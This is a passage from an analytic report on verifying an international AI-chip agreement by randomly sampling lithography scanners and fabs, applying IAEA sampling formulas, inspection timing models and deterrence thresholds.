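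Delay matters more for immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend accelerator, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A secret line as slow as SMIC's would deliver only four months' worth of accelerators in its first year, and would need three immersion scanners to deliver 100,000 H100-equivalents in that time.

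None of this protects against undeclared production in a declared fab, which already has the other machines, the staff and the service contracts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20, so inspectors would at least know where to look. But a fab with 20 EUV scanners could print the dies for 100,000 accelerators by diverting just 0.5% of each scanner's output. The exposure counts in the earlier example rarely revealed even a 3% diversion. If the 20 scanners in that example had all been EUV, the 10% diversion that inspectors could usually detect would have been enough for 1.9 million accelerators a year.

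### Values of D for sampling

D is each goal quantity divided by the output of one scanner, rounded up. The table shows the central case, with the range from the high and low cases in brackets where they differ from it.

| Goal quantity, H100-equivalents a year | D for EUV | D for immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 (1–3) |
| 1 million | 2 (1–7) | 7 (2–27) |

At the main goal quantity of 100,000 undeclared accelerators a year, one EUV scanner is enough even in the low case, so better engineering data would not change D for EUV. A larger goal quantity could, but in the central case D would rise above 1 only if negotiators tolerated several hundred thousand undeclared accelerators a year.

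Dry scanners have no separate value of D, because a violator who took only dry scanners could not make advanced accelerators.

For immersion scanners, the parties could set D at 1 or 3. Three is reasonable if they care about accelerators finished within a year of a scanner's disappearance, or if they trust the low case. But a patient violator with a well-run line would need only one scanner. Setting D too high makes the sample too small, so inspectors who want to be safe against that violator should use 1 for both classes.

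## How many scanners would have to be checked across the world fleet?

For a 90% chance of catching a violator, inspectors would have to check 4,500 of the model fleet's 5,000 scanners if the violator needs only one of them, but only 226 if it needs fifty. These numbers come from applying the IAEA's sample-size formula to the whole fleet as a single list. They hold only if inspectors can reach any scanner they draw and a check always exposes a missing, dummy or stripped machine. They don't account for travel between fabs.

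### The fleet as a single list

In the formula n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), N is now 5,000 and D is the number of scanners the violator has to divert. The table gives n for the IAEA's three verification levels.

| Scanners diverted (D) | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,419 | 1,465 | 528 |
| 5 | 1,846 | 648 | 219 |
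| 10 | 1,029 | 335 | 111 |
| 20 | 544 | 171 | 56 |
| 50 | 226 | 69 | 23 |

As in the fuel store, sampling saves little work when D is 1, but the sample shrinks quickly as D rises. Raising D from 1 to 2 cuts the 90% sample by about a quarter, and raising D from 10 to 20 cuts it by nearly half.

Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% takes 1.8 times as many checks when D is 1, and more than three times as many when D is 50.

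At €1,000 per minute of downtime, stopping the whole fleet for an hour would cost the scanners' owners €300 million. Stopping a sample of 1,029 scanners would cost about €62 million, and a sample of 226 about €14 million.

Unfortunately, the top row applies to EUV and immersion scanners at the main goal quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. The lower rows matter only for dry scanners or if the parties choose a much larger goal quantity.

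### Why count every EUV scanner?

A stratum should contain similar items, but a single list of the whole fleet mixes EUV scanners with dry scanners designed in the 1990s. If inspectors drew 1,029 scanners from that list, about 62 would be EUV, and a violator who took one EUV scanner would have a 79% chance of escaping detection.

Inspectors should therefore sample each class separately. For the 300 EUV scanners, the formula gives 270 checks at the 90% level if D is 1, and 111 if D is 5. The smaller sample is adequate only if the parties would tolerate nearly 4 million undeclared H100-equivalents a year, the output of four EUV scanners.

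With D at 1, inspectors might as well check all 300 scanners. The last 30 checks remove the remaining 10% chance that a violation escapes detection, and nobody has to draw a random sample or argue about what D should be. This would be an inventory audit, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes under physical inspection of fabs.

The formula gives the same share to check for a list of any length, so the reason for a full count of EUV scanners is that there are so few of them. Suppose the model fleet's other 4,700 scanners are 1,500 immersion machines (close to the estimate for ASML's real fleet) and 3,200 dry machines. If D is 1, raising the detection probability by one percentage point takes three more checks for EUV scanners, 15 for immersion and 32 for dry.

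The EUV list is also easier to check for completeness, because ASML, the only maker, publishes its sales. The quarterly and yearly shipments that Cutress collected add up to 73 EUV machines from 2015 to the middle of 2020, and anyone can continue the count from later accounts. Inspectors could compare the total with the declared list, allowing for scrapped machines.

Even ASML, the manufacturer, has to estimate how many of its old dry scanners are still in use, because it does not service every machine it has sold. It assumes that 33% of the machines it no longer services are still active (ASML, 2025).

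### Different goals for different classes

Total effort depends mostly on what the parties demand for the DUV classes. Every plan in the table except the first includes a full EUV count and gives dry scanners lower priority, with a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 20, a whole fab's worth in the model fleet. The figure of 20 is an assumption, since dry scanners have no goal quantity.

| Requirement for immersion scanners | EUV checks | Immersion checks | Dry checks | Total |
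|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with D = 1, and the same for every other class | 270 | 1,350 | 2,880 | 4,500 |
| 90% with D = 1 | 300 | 1,350 | 110 | 1,760 |
| 90% with D = 3 | 300 | 804 | 110 | 1,214 |
| 50% with D = 1 | 300 | 750 | 110 | 1,160 |
| 90% with D = 7 | 300 | 421 | 110 | 831 |

Relaxing the goal for dry scanners saves 2,770 checks, far more than any other change in the table, so sampling suits this class best. Sampling saves much less for immersion scanners unless the parties accept a larger goal quantity or a lower chance of detection. D is 7 for a goal of 1 million H100-equivalents a year, which is ten times the main goal.

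A violator who knows the inspection plan will choose the class of scanner with the weakest coverage. If inspectors check every EUV scanner but only half the immersion scanners, the violator will choose an immersion scanner, and the chance of catching it is 50%. Checking every EUV scanner still makes the violation harder, because an immersion line is slower and less productive, but the 100% detection probability for EUV doesn't apply to the whole scheme.

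Even if EUV scanners cost more to check, that may not be a reason to check fewer of them. The IAEA (1982) extended its game between inspectors and a diverter to cases in which a check costs more in some strata than in others, and found that the cost made no difference to the sample sizes. Once the goal quantity and β are fixed, the sample size for a stratum depends only on how much material the stratum holds.

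For scanners, the equivalent of nuclear material is the number of accelerators they can print. In the central estimates, 300 EUV scanners could print 285 million H100-equivalents a year, and 1,500 immersion scanners could print 210 million. By the IAEA's rule, EUV scanners should get almost 60% of the checks in these two classes, although they are a sixth of the machines. The rule is an approximation for cases where each item accounts for a small part of the goal quantity. With the smaller goals considered here, one EUV scanner could print nearly the whole goal quantity or more, and inspectors would have to check almost all of them under the formula.

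### Taking scanners from several classes

As at the fuel plant, a violator gains nothing by splitting the theft between classes that inspectors sample for the same goal and the same β. But rounding D up to a whole number again leaves a gap, and it is wider for scanners. Suppose that the goal is 1 million H100-equivalents a year, so that D is 2 for EUV and 7 for immersion. The formula then gives samples of 206 EUV and 421 immersion scanners. A violator could take one of each, which together could print about 1.09 million H100-equivalents. The chance that inspectors select neither is

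94/300 × 1,079/1,500 = 0.23

so the detection probability is 77% instead of 90%.

A full EUV count closes this gap. The violator would then need seven scanners, all of them immersion. Adding dry scanners would not reduce that number, because the calculation of D already assumes that the coarser layers are handled.

The list can also be split by country, which matters because the violator would probably be a state, and other governments would want a conclusion about that state. China's ASML fleet gives an idea of how large a national list might be. *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, a forum discussion, quotes ASML's China manager as saying that the company had about 1,400 DUV and metrology (measuring) machines there. The number is only a rough guide, since it includes the metrology machines and predates much of China's recent buying. ASML told Tom's Hardware (2023),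 in a correction to the original article, that the 600 in the title was a mistranslation.

If 1,400 of the model fleet's scanners were in one country, the formula with D = 10 would give 288 checks there and 741 in the rest of the world. The total is 1,029, the same as for a single list, because the formula takes the same share of each list. National lists therefore require almost no extra checks, apart from some rounding in countries with few scanners. They also fix the number of checks in each country, which would vary by chance in a worldwide draw.

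### When checks miss a defect

So far, every check has been perfect. Now suppose that a violator has replaced ten scanners with dummies, and inspectors check 1,029 of the 5,000. If a check recognises a dummy 80% of the time, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 1,029/5,000)^10 = 0.83

or 83%, compared with 90% for perfect checks. The loss is modest because the sample will often include several dummies, and the inspectors need to recognise only one.

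| Identification probability | Detection with 1,029 checks | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1,029 |
| 80% | 83% | 1,286 |
| 50% | 66% | 2,057 |
| 20% | 34% | more than 5,000 |

In the last row, even checking every scanner once would give only an 89% chance of detection.

These results may be too optimistic because they assume that each dummy has a separate chance of fooling the inspectors. A violator who builds ten dummies would probably build them all the same way, and a design that passes one check might pass them all. If there is an 80% chance that the inspectors' method works against the design, and otherwise it never works, the detection probability falls to 80% of 90%, or 72%. More checks with the same method could raise it to 80% at most. Inspectors could do better by using two methods that are hard to fool in the same way, such as comparing serial numbers with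 the maker's records and watching the scanner print a test pattern.

For EUV scanners with D = 1, there is only one dummy to find. If inspectors check all 300 scanners, the detection probability equals the identification probability, so only better checks can raise it further. The cost should be bearable for so few machines. At €1,000 a minute, stopping each for an hour would cost €18 million, although the real figure would probably be higher for the most expensive scanners.

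### Results for the real fleet

The real fleet is larger than the one in the model. This table applies the formula at the 90% level to rough estimates of fleet size, for ASML's machines in mid-2026 and for all makers together.

| Declared list | Scanners | D = 1 | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fleet | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,846 | 1,029 | 226 |
| ASML machines | 6,450 | 5,805 | 2,381 | 1,327 | 291 |
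| All makers | 8,500 | 7,650 | 3,137 | 1,749 | 383 |

A bigger world fleet does not make a violator need more scanners, so the sample grows in proportion to the list.

Leaving out old machines would offset much of the difference. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* reports that about 1,800 machines are still in use from the PAS 5500 series, which ASML introduced in the early 1990s. If ASML's total includes them, exempting them would shorten its list to about 4,650, a little less than the model fleet, and save 370 checks when D is 10.

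The EUV class is growing fastest. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of an earnings call, ASML expected to ship about 65 EUV systems with the standard 0.33 aperture in 2026, over 45% more than the year before. Adding 65 machines to a fleet of 280 would bring it to 345, so a full count would take 45 more checks than in the model. That doesn't change the case for doing one.

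Errors in D matter more than errors in fleet size. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 1,029-check plan, which was designed for 5,000 scanners and D = 10.

| Change to the plan's assumptions | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The list has 8,500 scanners | 72% |
| The violator needs only five scanners | 68% |
| Checks recognise a defect half the time | 66% |
| The violator needs only one scanner | 21% |

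Inspectors will know the length of the declared list, so they can adjust the sample size for it before they start. But they cannot look up D, because it depends on the goal quantity the parties choose and on uncertain estimates of scanner output.

### What can inspectors conclude from a clean sample?

If inspectors check 1,029 scanners and find nothing wrong, they have not shown that the other 3,971 are in order. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* says that after a clean sample of factory goods, there is always some chance that the rest of the lot contains faulty items. Customers and suppliers therefore agree on the largest share of faulty items they will allow. The goal quantity plays a similar role in an arms-control agreement.

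If ten or more scanners had been missing, inspectors would have had at least a 90% chance of finding one missing. They can therefore say with 90% confidence that fewer than ten are missing. The probability that the state is honest also depends on what other governments believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 90%.

For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance its rival has diverted ten scanners and a 95% chance it has diverted none. After the clean sample, it should lower the 5% to about 0.5%. A more suspicious government that started at 50% would still be left with a 9% chance of a violation, so a sample that reassures a neutral country may not satisfy it.

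The conclusion also depends on which scanners could still be missing. After a clean sample from the single list, up to nine scanners could still be missing at the 90% confidence level. If all nine were EUV, they could print about 8.6 million H100-equivalents a year. The plan with 1,160 checks covers all 300 EUV scanners and half of the immersion scanners. If the checks are reliable, a clean result means that no EUV scanners are missing and, at the same confidence level, at most three immersion scanners are. Those three could print about 420,000 H100-equivalents a year. This plan takes only 131 more checks and cuts the largest violation that could remain hidden to about a twentieth of its size, though that is still four times the main goal quantity.

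If inspectors find no problems in a sample, that is no evidence about whether scanners are missing from the list. If they checked only that each scanner was present and complete, it is also no evidence about whether undeclared chips were made.

Inspectors may also rarely find every sampled scanner at its declared fab, because owners move machines for ordinary reasons. ASML refurbishes around 30 systems in a typical year and sold 17 used lithography systems in the first half of 2026. If 30 scanners a year each spent three months between owners, seven or eight would be away from their declared fabs at any time. A sample of 1,029 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. The agreement would need a way to declare a scanner as in transit, with an address where inspectors could find it.

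## Which fabs should be visited, and when?

Sampling scanners at random saves inspectors very few trips. To have a 90% chance of catching a violator who needs 20 scanners, they must check 544 of the 5,000 in the model fleet. They can skip a fab only if none of its 20 scanners is in the sample, and the chance of that is about (1 − 544/5,000)^20, or 10%. They would therefore have to visit about 225 of the 250 fabs and check two or three scanners in each. With a sample of 1,029 scanners, they would visit all but two or three fabs, and with a sample of only 226, they would still visit about 150.

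Inspectors who want to travel less have to randomly select fabs as well as scanners. The best dates for visits depend on what the violator knows and how long the evidence lasts.

### Drawing fabs first, then scanners

In two-stage sampling, inspectors draw a random sample of fabs and then a random sample of scanners in each of them. Suppose they visit 125 of the 250 fabs and check five of the 20 scanners in each, and that a check always exposes a diverted machine. If a violator has taken four scanners from one fab, the inspectors have a 50% chance of visiting that fab. Once there, their chance of selecting at least one of the four is

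1 − 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 = 0.72

so the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.72, or 36%.

If the violator takes four scanners from each of five fabs, it has to escape five times, and the detection probability rises to 89%. In general,

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f × s)^F

where f is the share of fabs that inspectors visit, s is the chance that their sample in an affected fab includes a diverted scanner, and F is the number of affected fabs.

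This plan takes 625 checks. If inspectors drew 625 scanners from the single list instead, they would catch the first violator 41% of the time and the second 93% of the time, but they would have to visit about 233 fabs. Two-stage sampling therefore almost halves the number of fabs visited, but lowers the chance of catching each violator by four to six percentage points.

It does much worse against a violator who concentrates the theft. The table compares the detection probabilities for 20 diverted scanners.

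| Where the 20 scanners come from | 625 scanners from the single list | Half the fabs, 5 scanners in each | Half the fabs, all 20 scanners in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 20 fabs | 93% | 93% | more than 99% |
| 4 from each of 5 fabs | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| 10 from each of 2 fabs | 93% | 74% | 75% |
| All 20 from one fab | 93% | 50% | 50% |

If the violator stays within one fab, the detection probability cannot exceed the share of fabs that inspectors visit. Emptying a whole fab would be conspicuous even without inspections, since its customers would stop getting chips. But at the main goal quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, the violator needs only one scanner, and so only one fab. Inspectors would then catch the violator 12.5% of the time under the plan with five checks per fab, and 50% of the time under the plan with 20 checks per fab.

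### Why it can pay to check every scanner in a visited fab

Much of the time an inspection takes doesn't depend on how many items inspectors check. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) describes German stores for used nuclear fuel, where an inspector needs about five minutes to check the seal on a cask. Administrative work and evaluating the findings leave only two or three hours of a one-day visit for checking seals, enough for 24 to 36. If reading a scanner's serial number and checking its seal took as long, one inspector could cover a fab of 20 scanners in under two hours. Stopping after five scanners would save only 75 minutes on a trip that may take days.

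This does not apply to checks that stop the machine. At €1,000 per minute of downtime, testing all 20 scanners for an hour each would cost the owner €1.2 million. A nested plan would be better, with a quick check of all 20 and a thorough test of a few.

According to Sanborn and Lu, Markin found in 1988 that nuclear inspectors could get a higher detection probability from the same effort by verifying a random selection of facilities instead of all of them. Visiting every facility and distributing the effort among them at random brought no such gain. The result depends on each visit taking a fixed amount of effort, such as travel time.

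For example, suppose inspectors have 625 working days a year for the model fleet. Each visit takes two days before they check anything, and they can then check ten scanners a day.

| Fabs visited | Scanners checked in each | Detection of one missing scanner | Detection of four missing from one fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 25% | 72% |
| 208 | 10 | 42% | 80% |
| 156 | 20 | 62% | 62% |

Making fewer visits and checking more scanners at each works best against a violator who takes one scanner. The middle plan works best against one who takes four from the same fab, because ten checks already have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the four, and the time saved allows more visits. Since a single EUV or immersion scanner is enough for a violator, inspectors should normally check every such machine in any fab they visit. Counting all EUV scanners already requires visiting every fab that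 has one, so the random choice of fabs matters only for those with only DUV scanners.

### Objections to leaving some sites out

Since the 1980s, nuclear inspectorates have discussed choosing facilities at random. According to Sanborn and Lu, Gruemm suggested it in 1984 for similar facilities within a state, such as reactors, and Petit later thought the IAEA could not keep up with the growth of the nuclear industry if it kept inspecting all similar facilities in the same way.

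In 1987 Canty, Stein and Avenhaus modeled the idea as a game between a state and an inspectorate. The model's inputs are the effort needed to verify each facility, the chance of detecting a diversion there if inspectors come, and the total effort available. Sanborn and Lu point out that the model leaves out time, and that its inspectors cannot improve their chances by working longer at a site. Following the model's worked example would have radically changed IAEA practice. A sequel, *The Reduced Frequency Unannounced Verification Model* (Canty, Avenhaus and Stein, 1988), added false alarms from measurement errors and still found that the approach would save resources and make inspections less intrusive.

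*Allocation of inspection resources for international safeguards*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers randomising the quality of inspections as well as their frequency. Lu and Teichmann showed that the same mathematics can be used to choose dates, strata, and facilities across a whole country. An inspectorate can reach a given detection probability with many weak inspections on a fixed schedule or with fewer, more intensive ones at random. Sanborn and Lu expect the random inspections to take less effort because fewer inspections mean less overhead.

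The objections were mostly practical. In 1991, a group of IAEA consultants accepted the technical basis but worried about keeping plans confidential, about inspectors' morale, and about what the IAEA should report on a facility that it had not selected. Markin had noticed that a plan could violate the IAEA's criteria, as they were often written, even if it had a higher detection probability. An agreement on scanners could avoid this conflict by setting its targets for a whole country instead of for each fab.

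The IAEA and Euratom have since adopted a version of random selection for stores of used fuel in the European Union. Avenhaus and Krieger interpret the rule as requiring that each store have at least a 20% chance of an unannounced visit each year, and note that neither organisation has given a reason for that figure. Germany has 16 such stores, so it needs at least four visits a year. Each store would have a 25% chance if the four visits always went to different stores, but Avenhaus and Krieger calculate 21% because they allow for repeat visits to the same store. Without repeat visits, an operator visited in March would know that inspectors would not return that year.

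### When should large fabs get more visits?

The fabs in the model fleet are all the same size, but real fabs vary. If inspectors check every scanner in each fab they visit, and the violator needs only one scanner, size makes no difference. The violator will take the scanner from whichever fab inspectors are least likely to visit, so every fab should have the same chance of a visit.

A fab's size matters if inspectors check a fixed number of scanners per visit. If they check five, each scanner has a one-half chance of being checked in a fab with ten scanners and a one-eighth chance in a fab with 40. To give every scanner the same overall chance, inspectors would have to visit the larger fab four times as often.

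They should also visit a fab more often if a violation there would bring the owner more. In the ESARDA Bulletin (2022), Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger work out how to divide a fixed amount of inspection effort among facilities that differ in this respect. They assume that a violator acts in one facility at most, because it wants to keep the number of people involved small. If inspectors detect a violation at a facility with probability P, the violator can expect to receive

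gain × (1 − P) − penalty × P

Inspectors put their effort where a violator would expect to gain the most, and add more until the expected gain is equal at every facility they inspect. If they run out of effort before that gain falls to zero, they don't inspect the facilities where even a violation that was certain to succeed would gain the violator less.

Suppose two fabs each use a tenth of their output for undeclared chips. The fab with 40 scanners gains the work of four scanners, and the fab with ten gains the work of one. If a fab that is caught loses this gain and also pays a penalty worth four scanners' work, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection to make the violation pointless at the large fab, but only 20% at the small one.

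The same article applies the method to customs officers who have a fixed number of hours to search ships for drugs. The minimum search time that deters smuggling on a ship is proportional to the average time it takes to find drugs there, so larger ships need longer searches.

Spreading inspections across every site can be equivalent to concentrating them on a few sites chosen at random. An inspector with one hour for three facilities can spend 20 minutes in each, or pick one at random and spend the whole hour there. If detection probability rises in proportion to time, both plans give the same chance of detection. In the model fleet, checking four scanners in each of the 250 fabs and checking all 20 in 50 random fabs both take 1,000 checks, and both have a 20% chance of finding a single missing scanner. But the model leaves out the fixed cost of each visit. Including it would make the second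 plan far cheaper, because it takes 50 journeys instead of 250.

### Are random dates better than regular ones?

Two studies from the early 1990s reached opposite conclusions about timing. Sanborn and Lu describe both, although Sanborn was a party to the dispute.

Canty and Avenhaus considered a facility, such as a pond for used nuclear fuel, that inspectors could visit at the start of any month but only four times a year. The inspectors gave each possible set of four months a probability and drew one set at random. Canty and Avenhaus judged schedules by the average time between a diversion and its detection, and found that random schedules could make this time shorter than a fixed, periodic one. Sanborn showed for the same scenario that, within a wide class of schedules, inspectors could not do better than with simple periodic visits.

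The results differ because Canty and Avenhaus assumed that the violator chooses the date of the diversion before the year begins, while Sanborn assumed that it can wait and see when inspectors come.

Avenhaus and Krieger later solved both versions for a single visit between two annual checks. They assumed that the annual check exposes any violation. For simplicity, suppose the visit does too.

A violator who can wait can sensibly start either on 1 January or right after the visit. If inspectors come after a fraction t of the year, they find the early violation after a delay of t, and the annual check finds the late one after a delay of 1 − t. The longer delay is shortest, at six months, when t is one-half. Drawing the date at random does not help, because the two average delays still add up to a year, so one of them must be at least six months. Inspectors therefore lose nothing by announcing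 a 1 July visit in advance.

If the violator has to commit itself in advance, a random date does help. Inspectors draw a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and come after a fraction

t = 1 − e^(−u)

of the year. All the dates fall in the first 63% of the year, which ends in the middle of August, and later dates within that period are more likely than earlier ones. Whenever the violation starts during that period, the average time to detection is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. If it starts later, the annual check finds it sooner than that.

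| Visits between annual checks | Average time to detection if the violator commits in advance | Average time to detection if it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.6 months | 4 months |

Random dates help less when inspectors have few dates to choose from. If they can come only at the end of a quarter, because they must join other inspectors on a schedule, one visit gives 5.5 months instead of 4.4, and two visits give four months whether or not the violator can wait.

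A fab owner sees the inspectors arrive, so if a violation is quick to start, the owner can start it right after a visit. Undeclared production on a declared scanner could begin the next morning, which is Sanborn's case. Removing a scanner takes long preparation, so a violator planning this is closer to the one Canty and Avenhaus had in mind. On this measure, random visit dates would therefore do more to speed up the discovery of missing scanners than of undeclared production.

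### Weak visits, false alarms and more complicated games

Real visits can miss a violation. If each does so with probability β, and the violator can wait, Avenhaus and Krieger's results for up to three visits fit the formula

average time to detection = 1 / (1 + k × (1 − β)) years

where k is the number of visits between annual checks. With a single defect, 1 − β is the share of items that inspectors check per visit, so the average time depends only on the total number of checks. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example of a store with 100 seals, inspectors can check 78 seals once or 39 seals twice, and either way the average is a little under seven months. In a fab with 20 scanners, one visit to all of them and two visits to ten of them both give six months. Because of the fixed cost per visit, one full visit is cheaper.

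A visit that is less likely to expose a violation should also come earlier in the year. If the chance is only 50%, the best date moves from 1 July to about 1 May. This is because a violation that begins in January may go undetected at such a visit and continue until the annual check, which gives the violator more reason to start early.

False alarms hardly affect the dates. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) added false alarms to the case with two visits in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a later article with the same main title, and concluded that planners can ignore them when choosing dates.

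Small changes in the assumptions can matter a great deal, however. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) classifies the models by whether each side plans ahead or reacts, whether visits can happen on any date, what errors inspectors make, and whether the aim is to detect a violation early or before a deadline. That gives 36 combinations, and nobody has solved them all. Exact solutions for many sites at once are even harder to find. With four visits a year shared among the 16 German stores, three possible dates and at most two visits to any store, there are already 193,860 possible plans. An inspectorate for 250 fabs would have to rely on simpler rules and test them in simulations.

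### How long does the evidence last?

These timing models assume that a violation stays detectable until the next inspection. Announced visits can then work as well as surprise ones. But if an owner prints undeclared chips for a week and removes the traces before the next visit, announced inspections every three months won't detect the violation.

Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) deal with this problem in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*. Most of them worked at the IAEA, which uses random inspections to check that declared nuclear facilities have no undeclared uses. They calculate the probability that inspectors detect a misuse within T days of its start, where T is how long its signatures last at the facility (the persistence time). They also calculate the probability that a facility is selected at least once a year. If an inspectorate has no other constraints,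 they recommend the plan with the highest detection probability. That plan is difficult to find because planners have to compare whole sets of rules instead of adjusting one number. They wrote a software prototype, TRIPS, to help.

The simplest random plan gives every day the same chance of a visit, regardless of when inspectors last came. If they come λ times a year on average, and the evidence lasts for a time T, measured in years, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is

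P = 1 − e^(−λT)

With four visits a year, inspectors have a 7% chance of catching a violation whose traces last seven days, and a 63% chance if the traces last 90 days. The table's figures hold only if inspectors always recognise the evidence when they see it.

| Average visits per fab per year | Evidence lasts 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5% | 18% |
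| 1 | 2% | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% | 95% | more than 99% |

The formula depends only on the product of the visit rate and the persistence time. Making evidence last 90 days instead of seven therefore has the same effect as raising visits from four to 51 a year. Sealed counters on scanners would be far cheaper than weekly visits to 250 fabs.

Regular visits are better than random ones if evidence of a violation lasts longer than the gap between visits. Four evenly spaced visits a year are certain to catch any violation that stays detectable for 92 days, while four random ones catch it less than two-thirds of the time, because random visits sometimes cluster and leave long gaps. Random visits are better for shorter-lived evidence, because an owner who knows the regular dates can fit a violation that stays detectable for 90 days between two visits and avoid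 being caught.

Sanborn also considered this kind of deadline, such as three months to detect a diversion of used fuel. He found that inspectors should divide the year into periods as long as the deadline and inspect at the end of each with a fixed probability. With a probability of one-half per quarter, they average two visits a year and have a 50% chance of meeting the deadline. Visits on completely random days, at the same average rate, would give them a 39% chance. But the owner knows that inspectors come only at the end of a quarter, so this plan does nothing against a violation that leaves traces for only a week.

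A fixed quota of visits has a similar weakness. If an agreement allowed exactly four visits to each fab per year, and inspectors had used all four by September, the owner would know that no more visits were coming that year. It would be safer to set an average for each fab and fix only the total for the country.

### What happens over several years?

Suppose inspectors visit 50 fabs a year, a fifth of those in the model fleet, and check every scanner there. If they make a fresh draw each year, a given fab has an 80% chance of escaping selection in any one year. The chance that they select it at least once in five years is

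1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

or 67%. It is 36% after two years and 89% after ten. If a check recognises a dummy only half the time, and each year's check is independent of the others, the chance of detecting one within five years falls to 41%.

If inspectors draw a fresh random fifth of the 250 fabs each year, every fab has a 20% chance of a visit each year, including the year after an inspection. Inspectors could instead visit a different fifth each year, in random order, and be sure of reaching all 250 within five years, but the owner of a fab visited in the first year would then know that it wouldn't be visited in the next four.

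The chances accumulate this way only for violations that leave lasting evidence, such as a missing scanner, and even then detection may come too late. If a scanner disappears at the start of a year, inspectors who draw a fifth of the fabs each year take about four and a half years on average to reach its fab. In the central estimate, an immersion scanner that started work at once in a hidden fab would have printed about 630,000 H100-equivalents by then, more than six times the main goal quantity for one year. A 67% detection probability over five years is therefore much less useful than the same probability within one year.

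### How likely must detection be to deter a violator?

Inspections can also deter violations. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates this with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who thinks only about money gains nothing from riding without a ticket once the chance of an inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, a 5% chance is enough. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures came close to this rule, though habitual fare dodgers often spot the inspectors in time to avoid them.

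For an arms-control agreement, let d be what a state gains from an undetected violation and b what it loses if inspectors detect one, both compared with compliance. The state does better to comply if d × (1 − P) − b × P is below zero, which means that the detection probability P has to be greater than

d / (d + b)

The table converts this threshold into visits for the model fleet, assuming that a violation means taking one scanner and that inspectors check every machine in the fabs they visit.

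| Penalty compared with gain | Detection probability needed | Fabs to visit per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90% | 225 |
| Equal | 50% | 125 |
| 4 times | 20% | 50 |
| 9 times | 10% | 25 |

The IAEA's high, medium and low verification levels thus correspond to penalties of one-ninth of the gain, equal to the gain, and four times the gain. The IAEA did not derive the levels this way, and Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger argue in the ESARDA Bulletin that such levels are hard to justify formally. They prefer to calculate the amount of inspection needed from the gains and penalties. In their example with equal gain and penalty, inspectors must check half the items if the violator needs one of them, and 29% if it needs two from the same site.

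A hidden scanner keeps producing, so the violator's gain also grows until inspectors find it. If the gain is d per year and the penalty is b, the violator can expect to lose when the average time to detection is shorter than b/d years. With one visit between annual checks, and a violator who can wait, the penalty must exceed six months' gain. If inspectors reach a fab only once in four and a half years on average, the penalty must exceed four and a half years' gain.

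When the penalty is larger than deterrence requires, inspectors can choose from a range of dates. If the penalty equals eight months' gain, any visit between 1 May and 1 September will deter the violator. Kilgour, who studied on-site inspections in arms control, called such a range of effective strategies the cone of deterrence. In this example, 1 July is in the range whenever deterrence is possible, so inspectors can choose it without knowing the exact penalty.

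Nobody has measured these gains and penalties. In their 2010 study, Avenhaus and Krieger note that practitioners have not estimated them even for nuclear safeguards, and that other governments may take weeks or months to react seriously to a detected violation. A penalty deters less if states often fail to impose it. If the penalty is four times the gain, the detection probability needed for deterrence is 20%. That rises to 33% if states impose the penalty in only half of the detected cases and the violator otherwise just loses its gain. A government that expected AI chips to give it a decisive military advantage might value the gain at many times any penalty that others could impose. Deterring that government would take a detection probability above 90%, and inspectors would have to visit nearly every fab each year.

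False alarms can also discourage inspection. Suppose inspectors can decide in private whether to inspect. If owners always complied, inspections would produce only occasional false alarms, and inspectors would do better not to inspect. Owners would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that in this situation neither constant compliance nor constant inspection is stable, and that the owner breaks the rules some of the time. If the inspectorate instead commits itself publicly and credibly to inspecting with a particular false alarm rate, it can choose a rate that gives the owner no reason to cheat. Kumakura applied this model, the inspector leadership game, to Japanese fuel plants. An agreement on scanners could make the same commitment by stating the yearly number of visits and the alarm threshold in its text, while the inspectorate kept the choice of fabs and dates secret.

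## Would the conditions for valid sampling hold at chip fabs?

Declared scanners would mostly meet the conditions that make sampling valid at a fuel plant. They stay in place for years, so inspectors can choose from nearly all of them on any date, and owners can declare their positions long before a visit. An owner who has removed a scanner also needs weeks or months to reinstall it and get it working. Undeclared production is harder to catch, because a fab can stop it within hours. Sampling from the declared list also can't reveal undeclared scanners, and it doesn't work if the state chooses which fabs inspectors may enter.

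### Can inspectors reach every scanner?

Most of a fuel plant's output leaves before inspectors can select it, but if they don't check a scanner this year, they can check it next year, and its owner doesn't have to hold anything back for them.

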